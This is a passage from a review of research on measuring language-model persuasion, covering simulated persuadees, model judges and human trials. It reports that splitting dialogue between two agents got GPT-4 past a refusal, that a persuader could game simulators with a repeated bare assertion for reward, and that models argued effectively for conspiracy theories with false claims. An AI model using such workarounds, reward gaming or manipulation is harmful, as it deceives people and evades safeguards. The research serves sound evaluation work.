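The postprocessor edits both speakers' lines with access to the whole dialogue. It could rewrite the persuadee's second line to set up an argument from the persuader's fourth, which is the problem that separate speakers were supposed to prevent. Ma and colleagues don't report that this happens. Comparing the dialogues before and after the rewrite would be an easy way to check, and researchers who need each speaker's information kept separate could use the earlier drafts.

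The quality checks can't settle whether the speakers are unrealistically well informed, because they test how the dialogues read. Ma and colleagues used a model to generate 200 dialogues from a collection of social norms, about half of them taboos. Native speakers rewrote 400 of the lines, and annotators tried to identify the model's version in each pair. Both annotators were right in 29.25% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's wording was evidently hard to spot, but the rewriters had to keep its meaning, so an unrealistically well-informed remark would appear in both versions.

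Whole dialogues scored lower on substance. On a scale from 1 to 3, annotators gave them an average of 2.97 for whether speakers respond logically to each other, but 2.34 for whether they add relevant new information. In one printed example, a persuader sets out to recommend booing an opponent at tennis, but by round 20 he is praising the persuadee's integrity and the persuadee is thanking him. *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, lists low informativeness and wavering positions among the common faults of generated persuasion.

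A small comparison by Ma and colleagues favours separate agents over one model writing both sides. They asked GPT-4 and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, to each write a whole conversation in which someone encourages sexual innuendo on a construction site. GPT-4 refused all ten times and o1-preview refused six times. In the four dialogues that o1-preview wrote, the persuadees didn't argue back, although the prompt told them to resist. GPT-4 did write such a dialogue when separate agents played the two roles, and the persuadee kept objecting until the persuader backed down. This suggests that a model writing both sides can make the persuadee too agreeable even when told to make them resist, but the evidence is thin because it rests on four dialogues from a different model than the one used for the separate agents.

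The split also got GPT-4 to write material that it had refused to write alone, which raises a misuse concern. Ma and colleagues find some reassurance in the failure of most attempts to persuade an agent of something unethical. But they had told the persuadee to hold its position, so its refusals are weak evidence of safety, just as Bob's agreement is weak evidence of Alice's skill.

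## Language models as persuadees and judges

Most automated tests leave the persuadee's answer open, whereas Zhang and Zhou scripted Bob's. The result then depends on how one language model responds to another's arguments, and it applies to people only if the model playing the persuadee responds roughly as they would.

For *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) reran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. Seven of the tests need a simulated persuadee and three need a model judge; some need both.

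Researchers use models as persuadees and judges partly because studies with people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical. In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, a model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each of fifteen models 250 tries, and it would be hard to justify 3,750 attempts to cheat real people. Researchers can also test a hundred different arguments on a simulated persuadee from the same starting point, whereas a person would remember the earlier arguments.

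### One model tries to persuade another

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri et al., 2025) had language models try to persuade one another of 961 debatable claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. The persuadee first states its view and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argues for the claim, whatever its own view, and the persuadee replies with a new rating. The persuader makes one argument in the short version and up to four in the long one. The conversation stops early if the rating reaches 5. Every conversation ends with a final decision and rating from the persuadee.

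The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

- if agreement rises, (after − before) / (5 − before)
- if agreement falls, (after − before) / (before − 1)

A persuadee that goes from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, one that goes from 4 to 2 scores −2/3, and one that doesn't change scores 0. Bozdag and colleagues chose this formula so that persuadees with more room to move would not dominate the results. But going from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as going from 1 to 5, so a supporter who becomes slightly keener counts as much as an opponent who is converted. This could matter quite often, because the persuader always argues in favour and the models' first ratings clustered at 2 and 4.

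Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, were the most effective persuaders, about 30% ahead of Claude 3 Haiku. Most persuaders had their largest effect with their first two arguments, and most did better when they agreed with the claim themselves.

The models' ranking as persuaders stayed much the same across settings, but their ranking as persuadees changed. After one argument about a matter of opinion, Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest to persuade and GPT-4o was comparatively resistant. After several arguments, Claude 3 Haiku was the easiest to persuade, and GPT-4o was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o mini. On false claims, both GPT models were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant model.

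Other studies also find large differences between persuadees. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), susceptibility varied far more between models than persuasive ability did.

A persuasion score depends heavily on the listener model. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the persuader's ability as the share of cases in which the listener switches to a false answer, and the listener's resistance as one minus that share. If a persuader succeeds 70% of the time, it scores 0.7 for ability and the listener scores 0.3 for resistance. Both scores come from the same result, so they can't distinguish a strong persuader from a weak listener. Bozdag and colleagues deal with this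 by pairing each persuader with several persuadees and keeping the opening statements fixed.

### Whether the ratings mean anything

The test relies on the persuadee's own ratings, so Bozdag and colleagues checked them. They asked each model for its opinion repeatedly, and four of the five persuadees gave fairly stable answers. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were less stable, so some of its apparent changes of opinion may be noise. Graduate students also read 125 of the conversations and judged whether the persuadee agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgement matched the model's rating 76% of the time.

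False claims caused more problems. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B gave the maximum rating to the claim that if you eat watermelon seeds, "You grow watermelons in your stomach." It explained that the statement could be a useful teaching tool if the speaker presented it as a joke and then gave the facts, so it had rated a different claim from the one in the test. In other conversations, the persuadee convinced the persuader to change its position, reported strong agreement with the new position, and then lowered its rating when the final question repeated the original claim.

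When models reported that they supported a false answer, they also picked it in a multiple-choice quiz in 64% to 78% of cases. In the other 22% to 36% of these apparent successes, the persuadee had not adopted the answer firmly enough to choose it.

These checks all compare a model's rating with its other behaviour, so none of them tests whether a person would have changed her mind in the same conversation. For evidence about people, Bozdag and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, in which people rated their agreement before and after reading arguments by language models. Both studies ranked Claude 3 Opus first, Claude 3 Haiku second and Claude 2 third. Bozdag and colleagues call this preliminary support, which seems right, because two random rankings of three models would match one time in six.

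### Following people's beliefs turn by turn

To find out whether simulated persuadees change their minds as people do, researchers need to know how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Moore and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, a system that has persuadees report their beliefs before the conversation, after each message from the persuader, and after the conversation.

If a person's agreement starts at 30, rises to 70 after the first message, and then falls to 60, 55 and 50 after the next three, her persuasion delta is +20. Someone whose agreement rose five points after each of four messages would have the same delta. A simulated persuadee could therefore match her delta while responding to the arguments very differently.

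The human data come from 255 conversations with GPT-5, each with a different person in the United States. The comparison with the control group covered 171 conversations. Of the participants, 32 discussed standard debate claims, 106 discussed a decision of their own and 24 spoke aloud. That seems to leave only nine controls, too few to estimate precisely how much ratings change without persuasion.

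The turn-by-turn ratings fell into two patterns. Forty-four people barely moved, with an average final change of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 40 moved by 0.437 on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. The average over both groups is about 0.23, but hardly anyone's change was close to that. The split is less certain, because the method sorts people into groups whether or not natural groups exist. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mainly reflects how far people moved overall.

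They also had a language model label the persuader's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Among the 32 people with standard topics, belief changed less when the persuader relied more on authority. An older set of 750 dialogues showed the same association. The first result only just reaches significance (*p* = 0.048), and persuaders may turn to authority when other appeals are failing, so neither result shows that appeals to authority make people less persuaded.

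Asking for a rating after every message could also affect the conversation. A participant who has just entered 70 may enter 70 again to look consistent.

### A persuadee made of linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee whose beliefs sit in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities attached. The claim "Social media are making people stupid" might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. Suppose the persuadee thinks there is a 40% chance that they do. If they do, she gives the main claim an 80% chance of being true, and if they don't, 30%. Her overall belief in the claim is

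0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

If the persuader describes a convincing study of attention span and raises the 40% to 60%, her belief in the claim becomes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

These numbers are invented, but they show how an argument about one belief can carry over to another. The real networks cover 27 debate claims and average between three and four supporting beliefs each.

Each simulated persuadee starts with a low, medium or high belief in the claim and responds to one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or authority. After every message from the persuader, the simulator goes through three steps:

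1. A language model splits the message into separate points. It notes which beliefs each point concerns, how relevant the point is, which way it pushes, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program adjusts the probabilities in the network. A point has more effect if it is relevant and makes the kind of appeal that this persuadee responds to.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

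The language model still interprets the arguments, so its mistakes can affect the result. But it can't set the new belief directly, because that has to come from the network.

### A persuader that only repeats itself

Moore and colleagues compared this persuadee with two others. One was an ordinary language model that was given its starting belief. The other was also given a description of the network in its prompt but did not use it to calculate anything. All three faced six persuaders. Five were recent language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sixth was a naive persuader that answered every turn with the same sentence, "This proposition is true", followed by the claim, or "This proposition is false" if it was assigned to oppose the claim.

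| Simulated persuadee | Rank of the naive persuader, out of six | Gap between arguing for and against | Human-likeness, 0–100 | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2nd | 0.154 | 64.7 | 0.1454 |
| Model with the network described in its prompt | 1st | 0.236 | 64.2 | 0.1450 |
| Belief network | 6th | 0.077 | 81.3 | 0.1429 |

Repeating one sentence worked better than the arguments of four of the five language models when the persuadee was an ordinary model, and better than all five when the description was in the prompt. It came last when the persuadee was the network. Each ranking is based on 405 conversations per persuader, so a few strange dialogues can't explain the results.

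When movement in either direction is counted, the ordinary model also moved further in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5 (+0.076), while the network moved less (−0.069).

An ordinary model can respond unreasonably to a bare assertion. In one case, the claim was that governments should have the right to censor the internet. The persuadee's belief stayed at about 0.03 when GPT-5 was the persuader, but jumped from 0.03 to 0.92 when the naive persuader repeated its sentence. Moore and colleagues label the persuader in this case as opposing the claim, so the repeated sentence was "This proposition is false". If the numbers measure belief in the claim, the persuadee moved away from the persuader's position. If they measure belief in the persuader's side, it adopted that position almost completely.

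The persuadees were also easier to persuade of some conclusions than others. In one conversation, the model with the network in its prompt started with a belief of 0.01 that felons should regain the right to vote, and GPT-5 raised it to 0.93. When the model started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against the claim, its belief did not change. A persuader assigned the favoured side of such a claim would therefore look much more skilful than one assigned the other side. The network had the smallest gap between sides.

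Ordinary models often agree with whoever is talking to them, which could explain why assertion is enough to persuade them. A bare assertion gives the network less information, because it offers no reason that bears on the supporting beliefs. Most people would presumably lose patience with the naive persuader's repetition, which makes the network's ranking more plausible. But Moore and colleagues did not test that persuader on people, so no human result confirms the ranking.

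The evidence that the network behaves like a person is weaker than the evidence that ordinary models don't. GPT-5.4 scored human-likeness after reading each conversation and the belief ratings, and it gave the network 81.3 and real people 80.0. These scores show that the network's conversations met GPT-5.4's standard for human-likeness, but whether a model's picture of human behaviour is accurate is part of what the study was meant to question.

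The replay error compares the simulators with people. Moore and colleagues surveyed 76 people about one claim and related beliefs, before and after a conversation. They started each simulator from similar beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs, and the changes in its beliefs, were from a real person's. The three simulators scored between 0.1429 and 0.1454, a difference of a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. On this measure, the network did barely better than the ordinary model that a repeated sentence could persuade.

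Other people were slightly worse predictors than any of the simulators, with an error of 0.1507, but this measure favors guesses near the middle. Suppose three people end at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Guessing 0.5 for everyone gives an average error of 0.2, while using one person's answer to predict another's gives an average error of 0.4. A simulator can therefore get a low error by staying near the middle, even if it doesn't match how any particular person behaves.

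Networks of this kind also take work to build, and people differ in which beliefs they connect. The simulator isn't designed to represent trust or the feeling that an argument threatens who you are. Moore and colleagues treat the replay results as a pilot.

### Simulations matched with real people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on a larger scale in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK how much they agreed with a statement, showed them three comments about it from ChangeMyView, and asked again. Each participant did this for three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs.

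Six language models then simulated each person. Each model received the person's starting answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same three comments, and had to predict their second answer.

On average, the predictions of five of the six models were not detectably too high or too low. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference from people, 0.011 points on a five-point scale. Its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error of the six, but they were too high for some people and too low for others, so the errors nearly cancelled out. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error, 0.64 points on average.

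Even these averages depended on giving the models people's real starting answers. When the models had to guess the starting answers from the personal details, they put too few people at the extremes, and all six then got the final answers significantly wrong. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. The models' success with real starting answers is also less impressive than it looks, because many people didn't change their answers, and copying their first answers would have predicted their final ones correctly.

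People tended to keep their original answers, while the simulated persuadees changed theirs more often but by smaller amounts. A benchmark using these simulations would therefore overstate persuasion if it counted every change, and could understate it if it counted only large changes.

Pohl and colleagues also asked the people and the models to rank the three comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings had almost no relation to those of the people they simulated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People often disagreed about the comments, so no model could have predicted all the rankings well. The models' rankings varied much less, and they tended to rank the same comments highest whoever they were simulating. A researcher who used them to choose the best of three messages would get a consistent answer, but perhaps not the one the audience would find most convincing.

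Small changes in wording affected some models more than people. Half the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and the other half saw its opposite. After the comments, people's support for basic income fell by similar amounts under both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, support fell by 0.54 points under the first wording and 0.05 under the second.

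These results cover one step, in which a persuadee reads some comments and answers once. In a longer simulation, each round starts from the beliefs the model produced in the previous round. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which these beliefs move further and further from anything a person would hold. They didn't test this over several rounds, but it follows naturally from their finding that the models fail without realistic starting points. Such drift would affect persuasion tests in which a simulated persuadee talks for many turns.

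### Predicting which replies win a badge

Posters on ChangeMyView give a badge to replies that change their minds, so researchers can test whether the same replies would persuade a model. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a badge. They told eight models to play the poster, showed them each reply separately, and asked whether it had changed their view.

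They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two sets of judgements match with how often they would match by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had won a badge, so chance agreement was 50%. GPT-5.5 was therefore right about 58.9% of the time, because (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178, and GPT-4o mini about 54%.

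Some of the errors may be in the labels, since a missing badge doesn't always mean that a reply failed to persuade. Another person might also struggle to predict what changed a stranger's mind. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so random errors in the labels don't fully explain the disagreement. The models seem to judge persuasiveness by similar standards, which differ from the posters'.

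GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected about 62% of the replies that had won a badge, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted about 75% of those that had not. With the same persuaders, a benchmark that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as its persuadee would show persuasion in almost every case, and one that used GLM-4.7 would show much less.

Changing the prompt could reverse the pattern. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been the most easily persuaded, missed most of the replies that had persuaded the poster. Playing a role in the conversation seems to make models more accommodating, which fits the tendency of ordinary persuadees to accept bare assertions.

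The models also gave too much weight to some features of the replies:

- Models favoured replies that used the same words as the original post, while posters favoured replies that brought in something new. Tan and colleagues had found the same preference among posters in 2016.
- Appeals to personal experience, expertise or other sources of credibility worked better on models than on posters when combined with other appeals. Replies that combined credibility, logic and emotion persuaded posters 57% of the time and models 66%.
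- Models took frequent use of "I" and "my" in the original post as a sign that the poster would change their mind. It had no clear connection with whether posters did.

Confident wording helped persuade posters but made no clear difference to models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded posters 42% of the time and models 24%, but there were only around 60 of them, about 1% of all replies, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

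Chen and colleagues also list formatting, such as bullet points, among the features that models favour, but the evidence for this is thin. The estimated effect was slightly larger for posters than for models, but it was statistically significant only for models and just missed the threshold for posters.

A persuader that adapts to these preferences could improve its score without becoming more persuasive to people. It could restate the persuadee's own words, mention its credentials, and avoid anything unexpected.

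### When a model only judges

Bozdag and colleagues found that three language models performed close to chance when judging which of two arguments people had found more persuasive. The arguments came from the Anthropic study, which had measured how far each one moved human readers, and each pair supported the same claim. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 49.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only pairs with a large difference in human persuasion raised the scores to about 55%. A judge they trained for the task did no better than chance.

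Dementaviciute and colleagues got a much better result. GPT-4o's judgments matched people's on 77% of 211 comparisons between written rationales for a position in a debate, with a kappa of 0.62. People judged the texts in this case, whereas for the other result they reported their own beliefs before and after reading. The two results may be compatible, because a model can predict which argument people will call better without being able to predict which will change their minds.

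The judge's instructions can widen this gap. The prompt in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) has the judge rate effectiveness on a five-point scale. To earn a 3, the persuader must give reasoned arguments, respond to concerns and be flexible. A persuader could do all of these without changing the persuadee's view, so the score measures how well the persuader argued, even though it is labeled effectiveness.

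A second judge helps catch errors peculiar to one model. In the nine-test comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 re-scored the three tests that use a judge. It ranked persuaders almost the same as GPT-4o did on two of them, with correlations of at least 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.73 on the third, which uses a five-point effectiveness scale. A high correlation suggests that the judges are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence about people, because models agree with one another more than they agree with human posters. In their published comparison, Zhang and Zhou did not check the GPT-3.5 judge they used for CToMPersu against a second model.

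### When simulation is good enough

The objections to simulated persuadees do not arise when the real target is a model, as when a customer tries to talk a company's chatbot into ignoring a refund limit, or one software agent spreads a false claim to others. In such cases, Bozdag and colleagues' results on susceptibility apply directly to the models they tested. Their finding that GPT-4o resisted false claims better than Llama 3.3 70B does not depend on the models resembling people.

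Simulation works best for drawing conclusions about people when the question is about averages, the starting beliefs are real, and only a single step is simulated. Under those conditions, most of Pohl and colleagues' models showed no clear overall bias. Differences between topics and sets of comments sometimes cancelled out in the overall average, however, so success on one topic does not guarantee success on another. A campaign could reasonably use such a simulation to estimate whether a set of messages will raise or lower average support, provided it has surveyed the audience first and checked the simulation against people on similar topics. The simulation would be a poor guide to which message works best or how a particular person will respond.

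Simulated tests may also be adequate for finding large differences between persuaders. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that most of their nine tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but the tests otherwise agreed very little. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models, it was 0.00. Some of the disagreement came from models refusing certain tasks, but excluding refused and empty attempts raised the overall average only to 0.34. A developer who cites one automated score in a risk report has therefore learned little about how a leading model would rank on another test.

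Replacing one ordinary persuadee with another changed the rankings less. When Dementaviciute and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of GPT-4.1 mini in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Both persuadees were ordinary language models and may well share the same weaknesses, which could explain why the choice of simulator mattered so much more in Moore and colleagues' study. There too, the naive persuader ranked near the top with both prompted models and fell to the bottom only with a different kind of simulator.

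Researchers could test an existing benchmark's persuadee without paying human participants by adding the naive persuader. If it outscores most other persuaders by repeating one sentence, a high score on that benchmark doesn't require an argument. A persuadee that passes this test could still be unrealistic, so researchers would need to repeat some of the conversations with people. They could run thousands of simulated conversations to narrow down the persuaders or messages, then spend their budget for human participants on the few that remain.

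The risks are greater when developers use a simulator to train a persuader. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned collections of human dialogue into training environments and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to make language models more persuasive. Even small models made significant gains. Such gains would carry over to people only if the environment rewards what would persuade them. A persuader trained against Moore and colleagues' ordinary model could earn a high reward by learning to say only "This proposition is true". A more realistic simulator would prevent that, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train a manipulative model.

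## Experiments with human persuadees

Researchers run trials to find out how real people, rather than simulated ones, respond to persuasion. In a typical trial, a paid online worker rates her agreement with a claim, chats with a persuader for about ten minutes, and rates the claim again.

### The parts of a trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. Everyone rates the idea from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a model that argues for it, a human who argues for it, or a model that chats about holidays. Everyone rates the idea again, and the averages (invented here) come out like this:

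| Conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model argues for nuclear power | 40 | 54 |
| Human argues for nuclear power | 40 | 49 |
| Model chats about holidays | 40 | 42 |

Random assignment deals with self-selection, which was the main weakness of ChangeMyView. Participants don't choose their persuader, so the three groups should be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. The first rating lets researchers compare people who started with the same view, and see whether the model won over opponents or only encouraged supporters.

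In the control conversation, agreement rose by two points without any argument, perhaps because people had time to think. The model's effect is therefore 54 − 42 = 12 points, and the human's is 49 − 42 = 7. Without the human persuader, researchers couldn't tell whether the model is unusually persuasive or whether anyone could do as well by arguing for ten minutes. The model's lead over the human doesn't depend on the control group, because (54 − 42) − (49 − 42) = 54 − 49.

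### Changing one thing at a time

Models are convenient persuaders for experiments because researchers can change one thing about a model and keep the rest the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 19 models and 707 British political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They report 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000 for the version in *Science*.

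The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the persuadee's moral values. This avoids the problem in PersuasionForGood, where persuaders chose their own strategies as they listened.

| Change to the persuader | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
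| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the persuadee | 0.43 |

For comparison, the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved people by 8.34 points relative to the control group.

The second model in the third row was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

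The figure for computing power is less certain than the others because it comes from comparing different models. Larger models were more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues had trained them all for conversation in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had finished training by their own methods.

Giving the model personal information about the persuadee added no more than a point, whether the information was her first rating, her reasons for it, or details such as her age and party. This fits the view that a persuader can do well without theory of mind, that is, without working out what anyone thinks. But even a model without this information could read what the persuadee typed, and a good argument about housing policy may work on many people.

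### Facts, true and false

The instruction to use facts persuaded people most. Across the eight instructions, those that led the model to make more checkable claims were more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about a fact-filled reply, such as its length or confident tone, could explain part of the effect.

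More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, an automated fact-checker rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, the newer version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, to test whether false claims persuade people better than true ones or are just a side effect of making so many claims. The model didn't become more persuasive, which they take as some evidence for the side effect. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

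### Champion debaters against AI

If facts are what persuade people, competitive debaters are the obvious human rivals to AI, because they train to produce evidence quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested them along with several other kinds of persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The study, first released in June 2026 and since revised, includes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The researchers published their plan for each experiment before collecting the data.

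The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy. Persuadees rated their agreement before and after a typed conversation. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and they didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and was told to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

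| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
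| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament started with 1,154 workers and eliminated most of them over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted to choose the ten policy positions that the AI had to argue about. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

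With these incentives, lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the AI's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Such estimates pull each person towards their group's average, but without that adjustment, no more people outperformed the AI than would be expected by chance.

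Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. Between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees left without giving a final answer, and in the first two experiments they were less likely to leave when talking to an AI. If the people who left human conversations were the easiest to persuade, the human persuaders would look less persuasive than they were. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

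### When the AI has to write at human speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The AI's lead might therefore come from better arguments or from presenting more of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in persuasiveness between the AI and human debaters, partly by coaching the debaters. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee and what the AI would have said in their place. After coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, a difference that could easily be chance.

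In the same experiment, some persuadees talked to an AI that had to write like a debater. The researchers delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and asked for messages of about 51 words. Models often ignore such limits, so the researchers set a new target each day:

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. If the model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

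When the AI was restricted, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points, about as much as it beat the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver. Persuadees' ratings support this to some extent, since the limits lowered their ratings of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points and of how well understood they felt by about 7. But the restricted AI still made around 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the reported increase for the coached debaters implies only four or five. Its conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 4.7. So the AI used more words and more than twice as many claims to achieve the same result,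 and the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

The trial's results therefore depend partly on the channel. Typed chat suits a model that can produce 300 words instantly, and it keeps debaters from using their ability to talk fast. The rules of this chat may have slowed people further. The researchers disabled pasting for everyone to keep out text written by AI, whereas a canvasser in a real texting campaign could paste in a prepared paragraph. Persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply.

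The unrestricted result is the better guide to what a campaign that sends text messages could achieve, since the campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down. The restricted result is more relevant to whether models argue better than people, and it provides no evidence that they do. Neither result shows whether AI or people would be more persuasive in a spoken conversation, where listeners can take in only so many words a minute from either.

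### A donation trial with a control group

The fourth experiment used the same charity as PersuasionForGood, Save the Children, and added a control group, which the older study lacked. Persuadees talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about something neutral. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

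Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference is estimated more precisely, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Part of the difference comes from more people giving after talking to the AI, and much of it comes from larger gifts.

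The donations are better evidence than slider ratings, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary donations. The canvassing firm's record supports the objection. It had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 people, or about £36 each, and most people would think harder about giving £36 than about giving pennies from a bonus they had just received.

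### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Policy questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used claims that were nearly always false. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory.

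| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | When arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the model was on average about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. But with the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

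This study had no control conversation, because earlier trials with the same set-up had found almost no change among controls. Suppose belief would have risen by *d* points on its own, and let *F* and *A* be the true effects of arguing for and against. The researchers would then observe a rise of *F* + *d* in one group and a fall of *A* − *d* in the other. The drift cancels when we add these together, so it doesn't affect the 25.7-point swing between the groups in the first row. It could, however, undermine the claim that the two directions are equally powerful. If the drift were two points, the true effects would be 11.6 points for and 14.1 against.

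Instructing the model to be truthful cut the share of false claims in its arguments for a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%. The arguments became much less effective, partly because in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments kept about 64% of their effect, mainly because it selected true facts and left out their context.

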